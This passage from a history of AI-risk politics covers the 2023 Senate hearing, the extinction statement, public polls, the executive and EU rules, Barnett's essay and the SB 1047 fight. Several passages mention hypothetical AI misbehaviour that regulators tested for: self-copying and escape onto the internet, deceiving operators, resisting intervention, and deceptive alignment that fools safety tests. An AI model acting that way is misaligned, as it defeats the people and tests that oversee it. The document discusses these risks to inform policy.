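John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might, on purpose or by accident, use AI "to kill all of us", and to name two or three rules they would make. Altman proposed an agency that would license the most capable models and could revoke a license. He also wanted independent audits and tests for dangerous abilities, such as a model's ability to copy itself and escape onto the internet. Marcus wanted a safety review like the one for new drugs, and an agency with the power to recall products. Montgomery preferred rules for particular uses of AI, as in the European draft law, and at first opposed a new agency.

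Licensing, unlike a transparency law, lets the state block a model. Nine months earlier, Alexander had found nobody with a plan for regulating AI, but now OpenAI's chief executive, the Republican Lindsey Graham and the Democrat Peter Welch all supported a licensing agency. Richard Durbin, who chaired the full committee, could not recall companies ever pleading with senators to regulate them.

Senators in both parties had doubts about an agency to regulate AI. Josh Hawley, the senior Republican on the subcommittee, said that companies usually end up controlling the agencies that are supposed to watch them, and wanted to let people sue AI developers instead. Blumenthal warned that company scientists would "run circles around" an agency without money and expertise. Hawley listed the dangers he had heard about as lost jobs, invasions of privacy, manipulation of people's behavior and opinions,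 and damage to elections. His office's account of the hearing, *Hawley Co-Chairs A.I. Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing, Raises Concerns about Election Integrity* (2023), had a similar emphasis. Near the end, Marcus remarked that they had "hardly talked at all about long-term risk".

### One sentence on extinction

Two weeks later, on May 30, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a 22-word statement. It said that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" "should be a global priority", as with pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people signed, including Hinton, Bengio and the heads of the three leading AI laboratories: Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that no leaders of Meta, Facebook's parent company, had signed.

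Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told Roose that he had kept the statement short so that people who disagreed about the details could all sign it, and that a list of thirty policies would have diluted the message. He called it a "coming-out" for people in the industry who had voiced their fears about AI only in private. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quoted the preamble, which also said that "it can be difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe risks. If Hendrycks was right, many AI researchers had been behaving like the students in the smoke-filled room. The statement was a deliberate attempt to sound the kind of alarm that Yudkowsky had said would never come.

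The statement also weakened one of Alexander's reasons for keeping quiet, his concern that public warnings would turn the AI companies against safety researchers. Three of the companies' chief executives had signed its warning about the risk of human extinction, though signing did not commit them to do anything. OpenAI's leaders had separately proposed an international agency for AI like the one that inspects nuclear facilities, and they continued building their models.

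### What the first polls measured

The center's press release mentioned a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 61% of Americans thought AI threatened humanity's future. Reuters/Ipsos surveyed 4,415 adults in mid-May, of whom 22% disagreed and the rest were unsure. Other polls produced very different figures. Rethink Priorities, a research group that often works on catastrophic risks, surveyed 2,444 American adults online in April, partly to check results that the pollster YouGov had published earlier that month.

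| Poll (2023) | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters/Ipsos, May | AI threatens humanity's future | 61% |
| Monmouth University Polling Institute, January | Very or somewhat worried that AI could eventually threaten human existence | 55% |
| YouGov, April | Very or somewhat concerned that AI might end the human race | 46% |
| YouGov, April | AI is very or somewhat likely to cause extinction, with no time limit | 44% |
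| Rethink Priorities, April | Worry at least a fair amount, in daily life, about AI's negative effects | 28% |
| Rethink Priorities, April | Extinction from AI is at least moderately likely within 50 years | 22% |
| Rethink Priorities, April | The same, within 10 years | 9% |
| Rethink Priorities, April | AI is the single most likely cause of human extinction | 4% |

The same person could be in the 61% and not in the 4%. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will eventually wipe out humanity. They might say that AI threatens our future and that this worries them somewhat. But they might seldom think about it, consider it unlikely within ten years, and choose nuclear war as the most likely cause of extinction, as 42% did. The high figures show that people found the danger believable when a pollster raised it, while the low ones are closer to a measure of how much it was on their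 minds.

Rethink Priorities also asked people to guess how many other Americans thought extinction within ten years was at least moderately likely. The average guess was 18%, twice the 9% who said they thought so. If people were staying calm because others seemed calm, as in the smoke-filled room experiment, we would expect them to underestimate how worried others were. Rethink Priorities acknowledged that respondents might have been hiding some of their own fear, though they might equally have been bad at guessing.

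Support for a pause depended less on how the question was worded. YouGov tried three versions and found 58% to 61% in favor and 19% to 23% against. Rethink Priorities told respondents that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter and that others disagreed, and found 51% in favor and 25% against. Democrats and Republicans did not yet differ noticeably. After the extinction statement came out, Rethink Priorities asked the public about that too, and nearly six in ten agreed with it while about a quarter disagreed.

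Even nearly identical questions about regulation got different answers. In January, Monmouth University Polling Institute found 55% for and 41% against a federal agency that would regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medicines. In April, Rethink Priorities found 70% for and 21% against. News about AI may have changed people's minds in between, but the samples also differed. Monmouth telephoned people largely at random, while Rethink Priorities used volunteers from a website that pays people to answer surveys. Rethink Priorities adjusted its results for age, sex, race, income, education and party, but that does not correct for volunteers being more at ease with technology. This may partly explain why 48% of its respondents expected more good than harm from AI, compared with 9% of Monmouth's. Monmouth had also described AI as computers "able to think for themselves",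 which makes it sound more menacing.

Rethink Priorities concluded that Americans would be open to well-designed regulation but that more extreme positions might have little mass appeal. It also warned that some answers could be "pseudo-opinions" formed on the spot.

### Who controls AI, and whom it already harms

On the day the extinction statement appeared, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argued in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that it focused on the wrong danger. A "rogue human" with an AI's help, they wrote, could probably do anything a rogue AI might do, and much sooner. They argued that the greatest risks from technology have historically come from people using it to gain wealth and power, that the executives who signed the statement were best placed to do this, and that the rules those executives wanted would strengthen their position. Marcus had raised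 the same possibility in the Senate, warning that heavy rules might keep small companies out and leave only the big ones. Altman had told the senators that regulation should apply to OpenAI, Google and a few others, and spare startups. That would help small companies, but the leaders could still use a licensing requirement to keep out their next serious rival.

Lazar and his co-authors also argued that if the signatories believed current AI or its immediate successors might kill everyone, they should shut down their data centers. If the signatories thought the danger was far off, then bias, inequality and the abuse of AI by governments and companies were more urgent. The first point is a fair challenge to the executives, but the second is weaker, because a distant danger can be urgent if preparing for it takes a long time. For example, if someone expects dangerous AI in fifteen years and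 thinks that making it safe will take twenty, they should expect work that starts now to finish five years too late.

Researchers who study discrimination and other existing harms had made a related complaint about the pause letter. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) summarized their argument that talk of extinction drew attention and money away from people AI was already hurting. Some of these researchers had damaged their careers by criticizing AI companies, and now saw the same companies praised for worrying about the far future. The letter's first reference was a well-known paper on the harms of language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues, who publicly objected to the letter. The organizers replied that they cared about both kinds of harm and had supported rules against existing ones, including the European AI Act.

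The senators spent most of the May hearing on jobs, elections, copyright and children, which is evidence against the complaint as it applies to Congress. The complaint may have been more justified for research funding, about which the hearing provides no evidence.

Bristow and colleagues thought the division into two camps was largely a caricature. Neither camp trusted AI companies to police themselves, and both worried about competitive pressure and supported many of the same policies. They disagreed about how likely AI was to escape human control, which led to many of their other disagreements. But plenty of people fitted neither camp. Marcus, for example, signed the pause letter but thought AGI might be fifty years away and worried most about misinformation.

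### Too much publicity, too soon?

Some safety researchers were uneasy about how well the campaign was going. One argued in June that dangerous AI was probably more than ten years away. He warned that if nothing terrible had happened by 2028, people might remember the alarm of 2023 as they remember *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 book that many people now regard as a failed prophecy. Politicians who had spoken up would be embarrassed, researchers who had concentrated on existing harms would look right, and safety researchers would have lost their audience just as the real danger began. He advised his colleagues to say clearly that nobody knew when dangerous AI would arrive, and to avoid gloating or picking fights.

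Others thought the public was unlikely to decide that the warnings had been silly, because AI would keep improving and people would see it do more every year. But impressive products that seemed harmless might also make people less willing to believe in the danger. Many had expected nearly the opposite problem a year earlier, when it was hard to get anybody to listen.

### No laboratory paused

At the May hearing, Hawley asked the witnesses about the pause, and even Marcus said that he had signed the letter "spiritually, not literally". He wanted to delay the release of new systems to 100 million people, but did not insist on stopping their development. Altman said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start in the next six months. This was close to what the letter had requested, but Altman made no commitment. He objected that nobody had explained what would happen after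 the six months, and preferred safety standards that a model would have to meet. Blumenthal feared that foreign adversaries would keep developing AI during a pause. Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, said "Nobody's pausing", and Marcus agreed.

Google had announced six days earlier that it was training its next major model, Gemini. Anthropic released Claude 2 in July. The same month, Musk, the letter's most famous signatory, introduced his AI company, xAI. He had incorporated it in Nevada two weeks before the letter's date.

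In September, when the six months were up, Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told The Guardian (2023) that companies were caught in a "race to the bottom" and that he had never expected the letter to stop them. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had signed the letter, said in the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation on Advanced AI* (2023) that he had wanted to make experts' fears known and see how people responded, and that he found the results "mindblowing". By then the White House had obtained voluntary safety pledges from leading AI companies, but Marcus complained of "lots of photo opportunities" and no new laws.

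## Governments act and researchers revise their expectations, July 2023 to early 2024

On July 21, 2023, the White House obtained voluntary safety pledges from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Between July and December, China, the United States and the European Union settled on rules for chatbots or the models behind them, and 28 countries signed a declaration about the dangers of frontier AI. Several people who had expected governments to do nothing admitted they had been wrong, but others thought the new measures barely addressed the main danger.

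### What the seven companies promised

In the White House's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies to manage the risks posed* (2023), the companies agreed to test new models for dangerous abilities, partly with outside experts, and to publish reports on the results. The tests were to cover whether a model could help with biological weapons or cyberattacks and whether it could copy itself, an ability Sam Altman had mentioned in the Senate two months earlier. The companies also promised to protect their unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone who steals them run it. They pledged to share information about risks, reward outsiders who find flaws, and mark AI-generated images and sound.

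Pledges about particular models covered only those more powerful overall than any already released, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. A company could therefore release new models at GPT-4's level without testing them. The companies designed their own tests, and none promised to hold back a model that did badly. They intended to keep the pledges until regulation on the same subjects came into force, and the White House described the pledges as a first step toward binding obligations. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, said in CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) that the pledges were valuable but had to lead to binding regulation.

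### China's rules for chatbots

China already had binding rules on generative AI, which its internet regulator and six other agencies published on July 13 and which took effect on August 15. Companies offering generative AI services to the public in mainland China had to obtain their training data lawfully and keep output in line with "core socialist values". If a service could influence public opinion, the company also had to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. Baidu, which runs China's largest search engine, opened its chatbot to the general public only at the end of August, after the government approved it.

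China thus had pre-release testing that could block a product, which American safety researchers were still asking for. But a draft technical standard in October told companies to prepare at least 2,000 test questions, mostly about forbidden political content, discrimination and violations of people's rights. A model that gave acceptable answers could pass even if it was good at deceiving its developers. The measures also exempted research and any system that a company did not offer to the public, so a laboratory could train a dangerous model for internal use.

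### Biden's order and the computing threshold

President Biden's executive order of October 30 consisted mostly of instructions to federal agencies (Federal Register, 2023). The Department of Homeland Security had 180 days to evaluate whether AI could help people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and to recommend how to regulate models that might. The Commerce Department had 270 days to consult the public about models whose weights anyone can download, because users can remove their safeguards. The instruction with more immediate practical force was for agencies that fund life-science research to require the scientists they fund to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that follow a federal framework for screening orders.

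The order required AI companies to report to the government under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry for national defense. A company had to report if it was training, or planned to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations (single calculations such as additions or multiplications). It also had to describe how it protected the model's weights and share the results of its safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³ operations, a thousand times lower. Owners of computing clusters that could perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second had to report the clusters' size and location.

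The two main thresholds fit together. At its theoretical top speed, a cluster just large enough to report could train a model just large enough to report in

10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds, or about 11.6 days.

Actual training runs reach perhaps 40% of the top speed, so it would take about a month. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at around 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the threshold, so the rule was written for the next generation of models, not those already on sale. Computing power is a convenient measure because a company knows it before training begins, when nobody can yet test the model's abilities. It is only a rough guide to danger, though, since better training methods produce more capable models from the same number of operations.

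The order was in effect a transparency rule, with penalties from the 1950 law for anyone who willfully refused to report. It did not require companies to run any particular safety test or give the government new power to stop a training run or a release. But its definition of covered models included the ability to escape human control through deception, so loss of control had entered a binding American rule within a year of ChatGPT's release. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

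### Bletchley Park and the first safety institutes

On November 1 and 2 the British government hosted a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. A few days earlier the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had said in a speech that in the most extreme and unlikely cases humanity could lose control of AI completely. He added that people did not need to lose sleep over it yet, and that Britain would not "rush to regulate".

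In the summit's declaration, twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union similarly recognized that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether or not anyone intended it. They mentioned problems of control, agreed to study the risks together and planned to meet again, but accepted no obligation to pass laws. The governments also backed a scientific review led by Yoshua Bengio, which grew into the *International AI Safety Report*.

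Some safety researchers were unimpressed. One called the declaration "super vague" and said that it mentioned control "just barely". An attendee reported almost no discussion of AI agents, which act on their own rather than only answering questions, and suggested that officials couldn't imagine agents being dangerous because those of 2023 were mediocre. If governments worry mainly about abilities they have already seen, later summits may have the same problem. But this explanation is hard to reconcile with the declaration's concern about control, because no existing model threatened human control.

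Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute that week. The British one, since renamed the AI Security Institute, grew out of a taskforce with £100 million in initial funding. It planned to test models for abilities that might lead to loss of control, such as deceiving their operators, copying themselves and resisting human intervention. Several leading companies agreed at Bletchley that governments could test their models before release, but neither institute had the legal power to make a company hand over a model or to block the release of one that failed its tests.

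### Europe adds general-purpose models to its law

By late 2023 the European Parliament wanted to add binding duties for general-purpose models such as GPT-4 to the draft AI Act, while France, Germany and Italy wanted companies to regulate themselves through codes of conduct. France and Germany each had a promising AI startup that stricter rules might hurt. Negotiators reached a deal on December 8 that kept the binding duties but applied the heaviest ones only to the most powerful models.

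Developers of general-purpose models would have to document them, publish a summary of their training data and respect European copyright law, with some exemptions for open models. A model would be presumed to pose a "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer of such a model would also have to evaluate it, reduce any risks found, secure its weights and report serious incidents. Training GPT-4 probably took more operations than the European threshold but far fewer than the American one.

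The December 2023 deal left much of the detail to a code of practice that companies would help write. Companies could choose whether to sign the code, but they would have to meet the law's duties either way. The final text, adopted in 2024, allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover and lets the Commission require a developer to withdraw a model from the European market. The duties for general-purpose models did not apply until August 2025.

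| Measure (2023) | Legal force | Covers loss of control? | Could the state block a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July | Pledge | In part, through tests for self-copying | No |
| China's generative AI measures, August | Binding rule | No | Yes, before release to the public |
| Biden's executive order, October | Binding duty to report | Yes, in the definition of covered models | No |
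| Bletchley declaration, November | Declaration | Yes, briefly | No |
| British and American safety institutes, November | Voluntary testing | Yes, at least in Britain | No |
| EU deal on the AI Act, December | Binding rule, not yet in effect | Yes, as one of several systemic risks | Yes, after release, in the final text |

By the end of 2023, American and European rules had begun to cover loss of control over AI. Only China's government was already approving models before release, but it was checking them for other things.

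### Barnett's case against the inattentive humanity

Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch, a group that studies trends in AI, published *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* on November 1, two days after Biden's order. Barnett (2023) argued that many stories about AI catastrophe depend on the seldom-defended assumption that society will be "asleep at the wheel" unless safety researchers somehow rescue it. He found this assumption in Marius Hobbhahn's scenario, where the public forgets AI disasters within days, and in Eliezer Yudkowsky's fire alarm essay.

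Barnett thought the assumption made sense in the basement scenario, where governments would have had nothing to regulate until it was too late. But companies were now selling increasingly capable models to millions of people, and society was reacting. As evidence, he listed the pause letter, the extinction statement, the Senate hearing, widespread press coverage, Biden's order and the Bletchley summit. All this had happened while AI was still fairly harmless and had hardly affected the economy. He therefore expected rules to become stricter and broader as AI became more powerful and people grew more afraid of losing control of it.

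He gave three reasons for expecting this. First, people think ahead and often listen to well-informed experts. Second, AI would improve noticeably over several years, giving researchers time to show how particular models fail and everyone else time to get used to the idea that models are dangerous. Third, people naturally care about not being killed by AI.

The 2023 polls support the third reason well, at least on worry, though people who worry about AI can still vote on other issues, such as food prices. The first is weaker than it looks because experts disagreed about extinction risk, so a government could listen to them and still do little. The second is the most important, and it can fail even though the basement scenario was wrong. AI might improve gradually until it can do AI research without people, and then improve much faster than any legislature can respond. One commenter who raised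 this possibility expected plenty of regulation and awareness beforehand, but thought the rules would not be able to keep up.

Another objection is that resistance to regulation may grow along with AI's power. A commenter cited the oil, tobacco and asbestos industries, which were profitable and held off effective rules for decades even though their harms were much easier to understand than AI's. Barnett's evidence came from 2023, when AI companies earned relatively little from their models and restricting them cost the economy almost nothing. A model that ran half the country's offices would frighten people more, but more customers and richer owners would defend it.

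He said that he was describing a trend and did not think the existing rules were adequate. When a critic pressed him, he explained that he was judging society's response relative to the evidence and AI capabilities at the time. By that standard, the response in 2023 was quick. The British government was already preparing to test whether AI systems could escape human control, though none had yet come close to doing so.

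### Better rules instead of more campaigning

Because Barnett expected substantial regulation anyway, he advised safety researchers to spend less effort on demanding it and more on making it good. He opposed broad public campaigns and was particularly skeptical of a proposal to slow AI down with "stupid regulations". He thought politicians rarely ignore safety altogether but often write bad technology laws. His example was the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which made it illegal to bypass copy protection even for people who violated no copyright. Critics say it discouraged research on cryptography and made computer systems less secure while hardly reducing piracy.

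Barnett also wanted researchers to ask which problems society would solve without their help. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, had told him not to expect governments to adopt any testing system "robust to deceptive alignment", meaning one that works even on an AI that behaves well only because it knows people are checking. Barnett disagreed, and gave odds that the United States would adopt sensible requirements for detecting such deception by 2035. He was less hopeful about long-term "value drift", in which the values of future AI systems gradually move away from human ones, and suggested that researchers work on that instead.

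Some readers found the advice hard to use. One pointed out that most people working on AI policy were already trying to make it careful and well-informed, and could think of little useful work on value drift. Another thought that tests for deception were unlikely to catch the most important cases, because nobody had the tools to tell an honest model from one that was sufficiently good at deception. If so, a government might require such tests and be falsely reassured when a model passed them.

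Within days of the essay's publication, Sammy Martin cited the British institute's plans in a reply to Barnett as evidence against the gloomier view. A major government was already paying for tests to detect deceptive alignment, even though no case of it was known. He also expected the institute to work with researchers who took the problem seriously, which would make superficial tests less likely. His argument answers the fear that officials would never worry about deception, but detecting it was a technical problem that extra funding was not guaranteed to solve.

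### Did safety researchers cause the response?

The most common objection was that none of this had "just happened". One commenter replied that the safety movement had put an enormous amount of work into it, and that the situation would have been very different without that work. He drew nearly the opposite lesson, that efforts to influence governments were succeeding and people should therefore increase them. Another commenter thought that most of the recent victories depended on such efforts, and that safety advocates would need more people as opponents of regulation began to lobby harder.

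Barnett's advice depends on who is right. The campaigners could safely do something else if governments would have acted anyway, but if governments acted because of the campaign, stopping it might also stop the regulation.

Barnett thought the timing supported his view. Governments acted right after impressive new language models came out, which suggested that the models, rather than a special push by effective altruists, had prompted them. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do as much good as possible, and its donors have paid for much of the work on AI safety.) Safety researchers had been warning about extinction for two decades by then, and governments had done very little in response.

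One of Barnett's critics brought up China and Europe, but both provide further evidence for Barnett's view. Chinese officials had regulated recommendation algorithms and deepfakes before turning to chatbots. Worries about extinction had much less influence there, although a Chinese standards committee had discussed algorithmic "self-improvement" in a 2019 paper. The European Commission had proposed its AI Act before most politicians had heard of extinction risk from AI. So governments evidently wanted to regulate AI whether or not safety researchers urged them to.

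But the same critic thought that parts of Biden's order clearly reflected their concerns. Without them, he guessed, the administration would have produced something like its 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, a nonbinding document about discrimination, privacy and similar harms. Whether governments regulate AI is a separate question from what they regulate. China required companies to test chatbots, but largely for political content, while the White House asked companies to test whether models could copy themselves. Paul Christiano's research group had tested GPT-4 for that ability before its release.

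There is other evidence that safety researchers influenced governments. Ian Hogarth, who led the British taskforce, had published an essay in April 2023 calling for a slowdown in the race to build "God-like AI", and his advisers included Bengio and Christiano. In Europe, the Future of Life Institute had lobbied since 2021 for the AI Act to cover general-purpose systems, so the December deal is weaker evidence than the original draft that regulation would have come without safety researchers. In a reply to Barnett, Siebe Rozendal argued that years of groundwork had made the subject respectable, so that famous scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio could read the arguments and speak up. If he is right, the movement had some influence even on experts who seemed to have changed their minds independently.

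But a list of contacts doesn't show that those contacts changed the result. Officials choose their advisers, and a government already worried about losing control of AI will naturally hire people who have thought about it. Ulrik Horn mentioned a ranking of AI think tanks that placed two institutes concerned with extinction risk above Chatham House, a much older and better-known British institute. Rozendal warned against relying too heavily on the ranking, since several little-known institutes also ranked quite high. Even a good reputation would not prove influence over a particular law.

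Chance may also have played a small part. Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, said the president had watched the latest *Mission: Impossible* film, whose villain is a rogue AI, and had found plenty more to worry about. Yudkowsky had predicted in 2017 that a Hollywood movie might set off a panic about AI. The film added at most a little to the push for an order, since Biden had met AI experts in San Francisco in June and his staff were already working on an order in July.

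To measure the researchers' effect, we would need to know how the US and British governments would have reacted to ChatGPT if nobody had spent twenty years warning about extinction. China is a poor substitute because its government routinely censors new media. The years before ChatGPT don't settle the question either, since they show only that warnings achieved little without impressive products. If public alarm gave politicians a reason to act and safety researchers had proposals ready, both may have been necessary. In that case, the credit can't be divided between them, because the result depended on having both.

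One critic complained that Barnett's forecast assumed safety researchers would keep intervening and did not predict what would happen without them. Barnett answered that they almost certainly would intervene, so a forecast that assumed otherwise would have little value. That is a good reason to forecast something people can eventually check. But he was advising some of these researchers to stop campaigning, and the value of that advice depends on what would happen if they stopped.

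### Who had been wrong, and about what

Many commenters began their replies by admitting error or surprise. One wrote that much of the community, "including me", had been wrong, or at least wrong in direction, about how much AI regulation there would be and how quickly. Another gave Barnett "full credit" for foreseeing it. A third had been surprised that governments were moving in the right direction, but did not expect them to get the details right.

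A commenter called JWS, replying to Barnett, offered four explanations for the mistake: many safety researchers around San Francisco were libertarians with a low opinion of government; an old LessWrong slogan, "Politics is the Mind-Killer", had discouraged people from discussing politics; those who expected AI to take off within weeks thought politics would be irrelevant; and many had seen AI risk as a purely technical problem. JWS admitted that the first explanation was an overly broad stereotype, and another commenter pointed out that the essay behind the slogan only advised people against using politics to practice clear thinking.

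Martin suggested a simpler explanation. Researchers who found the danger obvious in 2021 saw governments doing nothing and concluded that governments were incapable. But most officials had not yet seen evidence they found convincing, and they acted once they did, though not necessarily well. He thought some people would have given events only a 2 percent chance of going at least this well, but that events had gone only slightly better than he himself had expected. His explanation fits the speed of the reaction in 2023, and it implies that officials could lose interest if the evidence began to look less convincing.

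Others doubted that the talk would lead to much. Harrison Durland agreed that the previous weeks should make the pessimists reconsider, but he wanted somebody to check how often politicians had acted after talking a great deal about earlier dangers. Nobody in the discussion had those figures, so Barnett was extrapolating from a single busy year. Durland feared that governments would delay the rules, weaken them or aim them at lesser risks, then move on to the next crisis.

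People who thought it was extremely difficult to make superintelligence safe saw even well-designed regulation as only modestly good news. One commenter called the recent measures "slightly encouraging", mainly because they made it a little more likely that governments would one day agree to halt AI development altogether. He argued that engineers who build other dangerous things can usually explain how those things work and predict what they will do, but nobody could do this for AI. Until that changed, little short of a halt would reassure him much. Greg Colbourn, who wanted a moratorium, worried that the Bletchley summit had not even considered one. He thought companies were accepting a risk of catastrophe at least a thousand times higher than the public would tolerate from nuclear power.

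Barnett had anticipated this position and written that he saw no strong evidence for it, and Colbourn replied that he saw none against it. They agreed on what governments had done but disagreed on how hard the technical problem was and which side should bear the burden of proof.

Even people who feared extinction from AI disagreed about whether to halt its development. In September 2023, Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism organized a debate about pausing AI. Scott Alexander reported in Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* that all the participants thought AI was dangerous, but they disagreed about what "pause" meant, whether one was possible and whether it would help. They came closest to agreeing on what a successful pause would involve. Governments would ban models above some limit, such as the computing power used for GPT-4, and would either leave smaller models alone or have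 an agency approve them, as the FDA does with drugs. No measure taken in 2023 was nearly that strict.

### MIRI turns to politics

In January 2024 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. MIRI had changed direction before. It began in 2000 by trying to bring about superhuman AI as quickly as possible, assuming that a more intelligent being would also be more moral. Yudkowsky concluded that this was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to making such an AI safe. It started an ambitious research program in 2017, but admitted in 2020 that the program had largely failed.

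Malo Bourgon, the institute's new chief executive, said it had turned to politics partly because it had become even more pessimistic about research. One cause of this pessimism was that GPT-4 and its immediate predecessor had impressed some staff more than they expected. In a fall 2023 poll, most of the institute's researchers expected AGI within ten years, with a median of nine. They thought it very unlikely that anyone would learn to control such an AI by then.

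The other reason was "a glimmer of hope" about governments. Yudkowsky's article calling for a worldwide ban on large training runs had been the most visited page on TIME's website for a week, and people outside the field had responded more sensibly than the institute expected. Late in the year Bourgon attended a Senate forum on AI, which Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, opened by asking the guests for their "p(doom)", the probability they gave to an AI catastrophe. Senators listened and took notes. Bourgon wrote that at the beginning of the year the institute would not have predicted this level of interest.

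MIRI, which belonged to the most pessimistic part of the field, admitted during this period that it had underestimated how much attention the public and politicians would pay to the issue. It wanted the major governments to agree to halt progress toward superhuman AI until people understood it far better and could keep it away from reckless users. If governments weren't ready for that, MIRI wanted them at least to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to shut down a dangerous project or the whole field later. It considered these efforts "very unlikely to save us", but thought everything else was even less likely to work.

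Lisa Thiergart, who worked at the institute, disagreed. She thought research was what the institute did best in the long run. Over the next one to three years, she expected more from persuading decision-makers at AI companies and building scientific agreement about the risks than from substantial regulation. Outside the institute, one critic predicted that it would achieve little in politics and would discourage people from doing technical work. Another reader thought it was too early to give up on research, since perhaps only ten or twenty people had ever tried an original approach. He compared researchers to the nineteenth-century physicists who spent decades looking for the ether, a substance thought to carry light, because they all shared a mistaken idea of space and time.

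Telling everyone that the problem was nearly impossible also carried a political risk. If AI systems seemed to become safer over the next few years, whether or not they did, an institute that had said this would lose its audience. A staff member replied that he was comfortable relying on the premise that nobody would solve the problem in time. He said that without this premise, he would be much less enthusiastic about government intervention.

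Barnett rejected that premise in April 2024, writing in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform* that judging an AI's behavior is usually easier than producing it. People could therefore train a model slightly smarter than themselves to behave well, then use it to help with the next one. He still expected society to respond strongly by default, which was one reason he was less inclined to support heavy regulation.

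## Governments step back and American states pass narrower laws, 2024 and 2025

Matthew Barnett had forecast that rules would become stricter as AI improved, and at the start of 2024 that seemed to be happening. The EU was finishing its AI Act, Britain and the United States had institutes for testing frontier models, and in February a California senator introduced a bill that went further than Biden's order. By the end of 2025 AI had improved a great deal, but the US government had repealed Biden's order and was trying to stop the states from regulating AI. California and New York still passed laws, but only after dropping the provisions that would have let a court stop a dangerous model.

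### Companies set their own limits in Seoul

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul that followed the one at Bletchley Park, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included the leading American developers and one Chinese company, Zhipu AI. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, stating what level of risk from a model it would consider intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risk below that level.

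These commitments were an advance on paper, because the White House pledges of 2023 had not committed anyone to hold back a model. But each company chose its own limits, and nobody could penalize it for ignoring them. Most signatories had published at least a draft by the deadline in February 2025.

### What SB 1047 would have required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047 on February 7, 2024. One of its three sponsors was the Center for AI Safety, which had organized the 2023 statement on extinction. The others were the youth group Encode Justice and Economic Security Project Action, which wanted the state to build a public computing cluster for researchers.

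The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million worth of computing power to train. Probably no model on sale at the time was that large. Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, publish a safety plan and be able to shut the model down promptly. Developers would also have had to take "reasonable care" to prevent critical harm, which included mass casualties from a biological weapon and $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The term also covered deaths or damage on that scale caused by a model acting with little human oversight, if the same act by a human would be a serious crime.

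The bill would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It would have required them to undergo a yearly outside audit and report safety incidents within 72 hours, and it would have protected employees who reported dangers. Owners of large computing clusters would have had to identify their biggest customers and find out whether those customers meant to train a covered model.

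Under SB 1047, the attorney general could have sought a fine if a violation killed or injured someone, damaged property or imminently threatened public safety. The fine could have been up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $200 million of computing power, the maximum fines would have been $20 million and $60 million. The attorney general could also have asked a judge for an injunction, which could have blocked a model's release, but the bill would not have created the licensing agency that senators had discussed with Sam Altman in 2023.

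Critics concentrated on the shutdown requirement. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, argued that it would devastate open-source AI because developers cannot switch off copies that other people have downloaded. But the final text applied the requirement only to models and copies that the developer controlled.

Developers who publish their models' weights had a better objection to another provision. The duty of care covered copies that other people had modified, so a company such as Meta would have had to predict what others might turn its model into, which is very hard. The same difficulty makes safety researchers worry about published weights, because nobody can recall them afterward.

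### The fight over the bill

Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* reported that every major AI company was either lobbying against SB 1047 or belonged to a trade group that was. In letters quoted by Local News Matters, Google warned that California would become "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, and more than 130 startup founders wrote that vague language could "kill California tech". The bill posed little direct threat to the startups, because hardly any of them could spend $100 million on training a model, but many built products on models that larger companies released for free.

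Wiener weakened the bill on August 15 in response to industry advice. According to Bustamante, writing for the European Audiovisual Observatory, he dropped a new state division for frontier models and a penalty for perjury. The final bill still had a nine-member board, mainly to approve changes to the definition of a covered model. Pluribus News reported that Anthropic then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs". Elon Musk, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA also supported it, while OpenAI, Google and Meta remained opposed.

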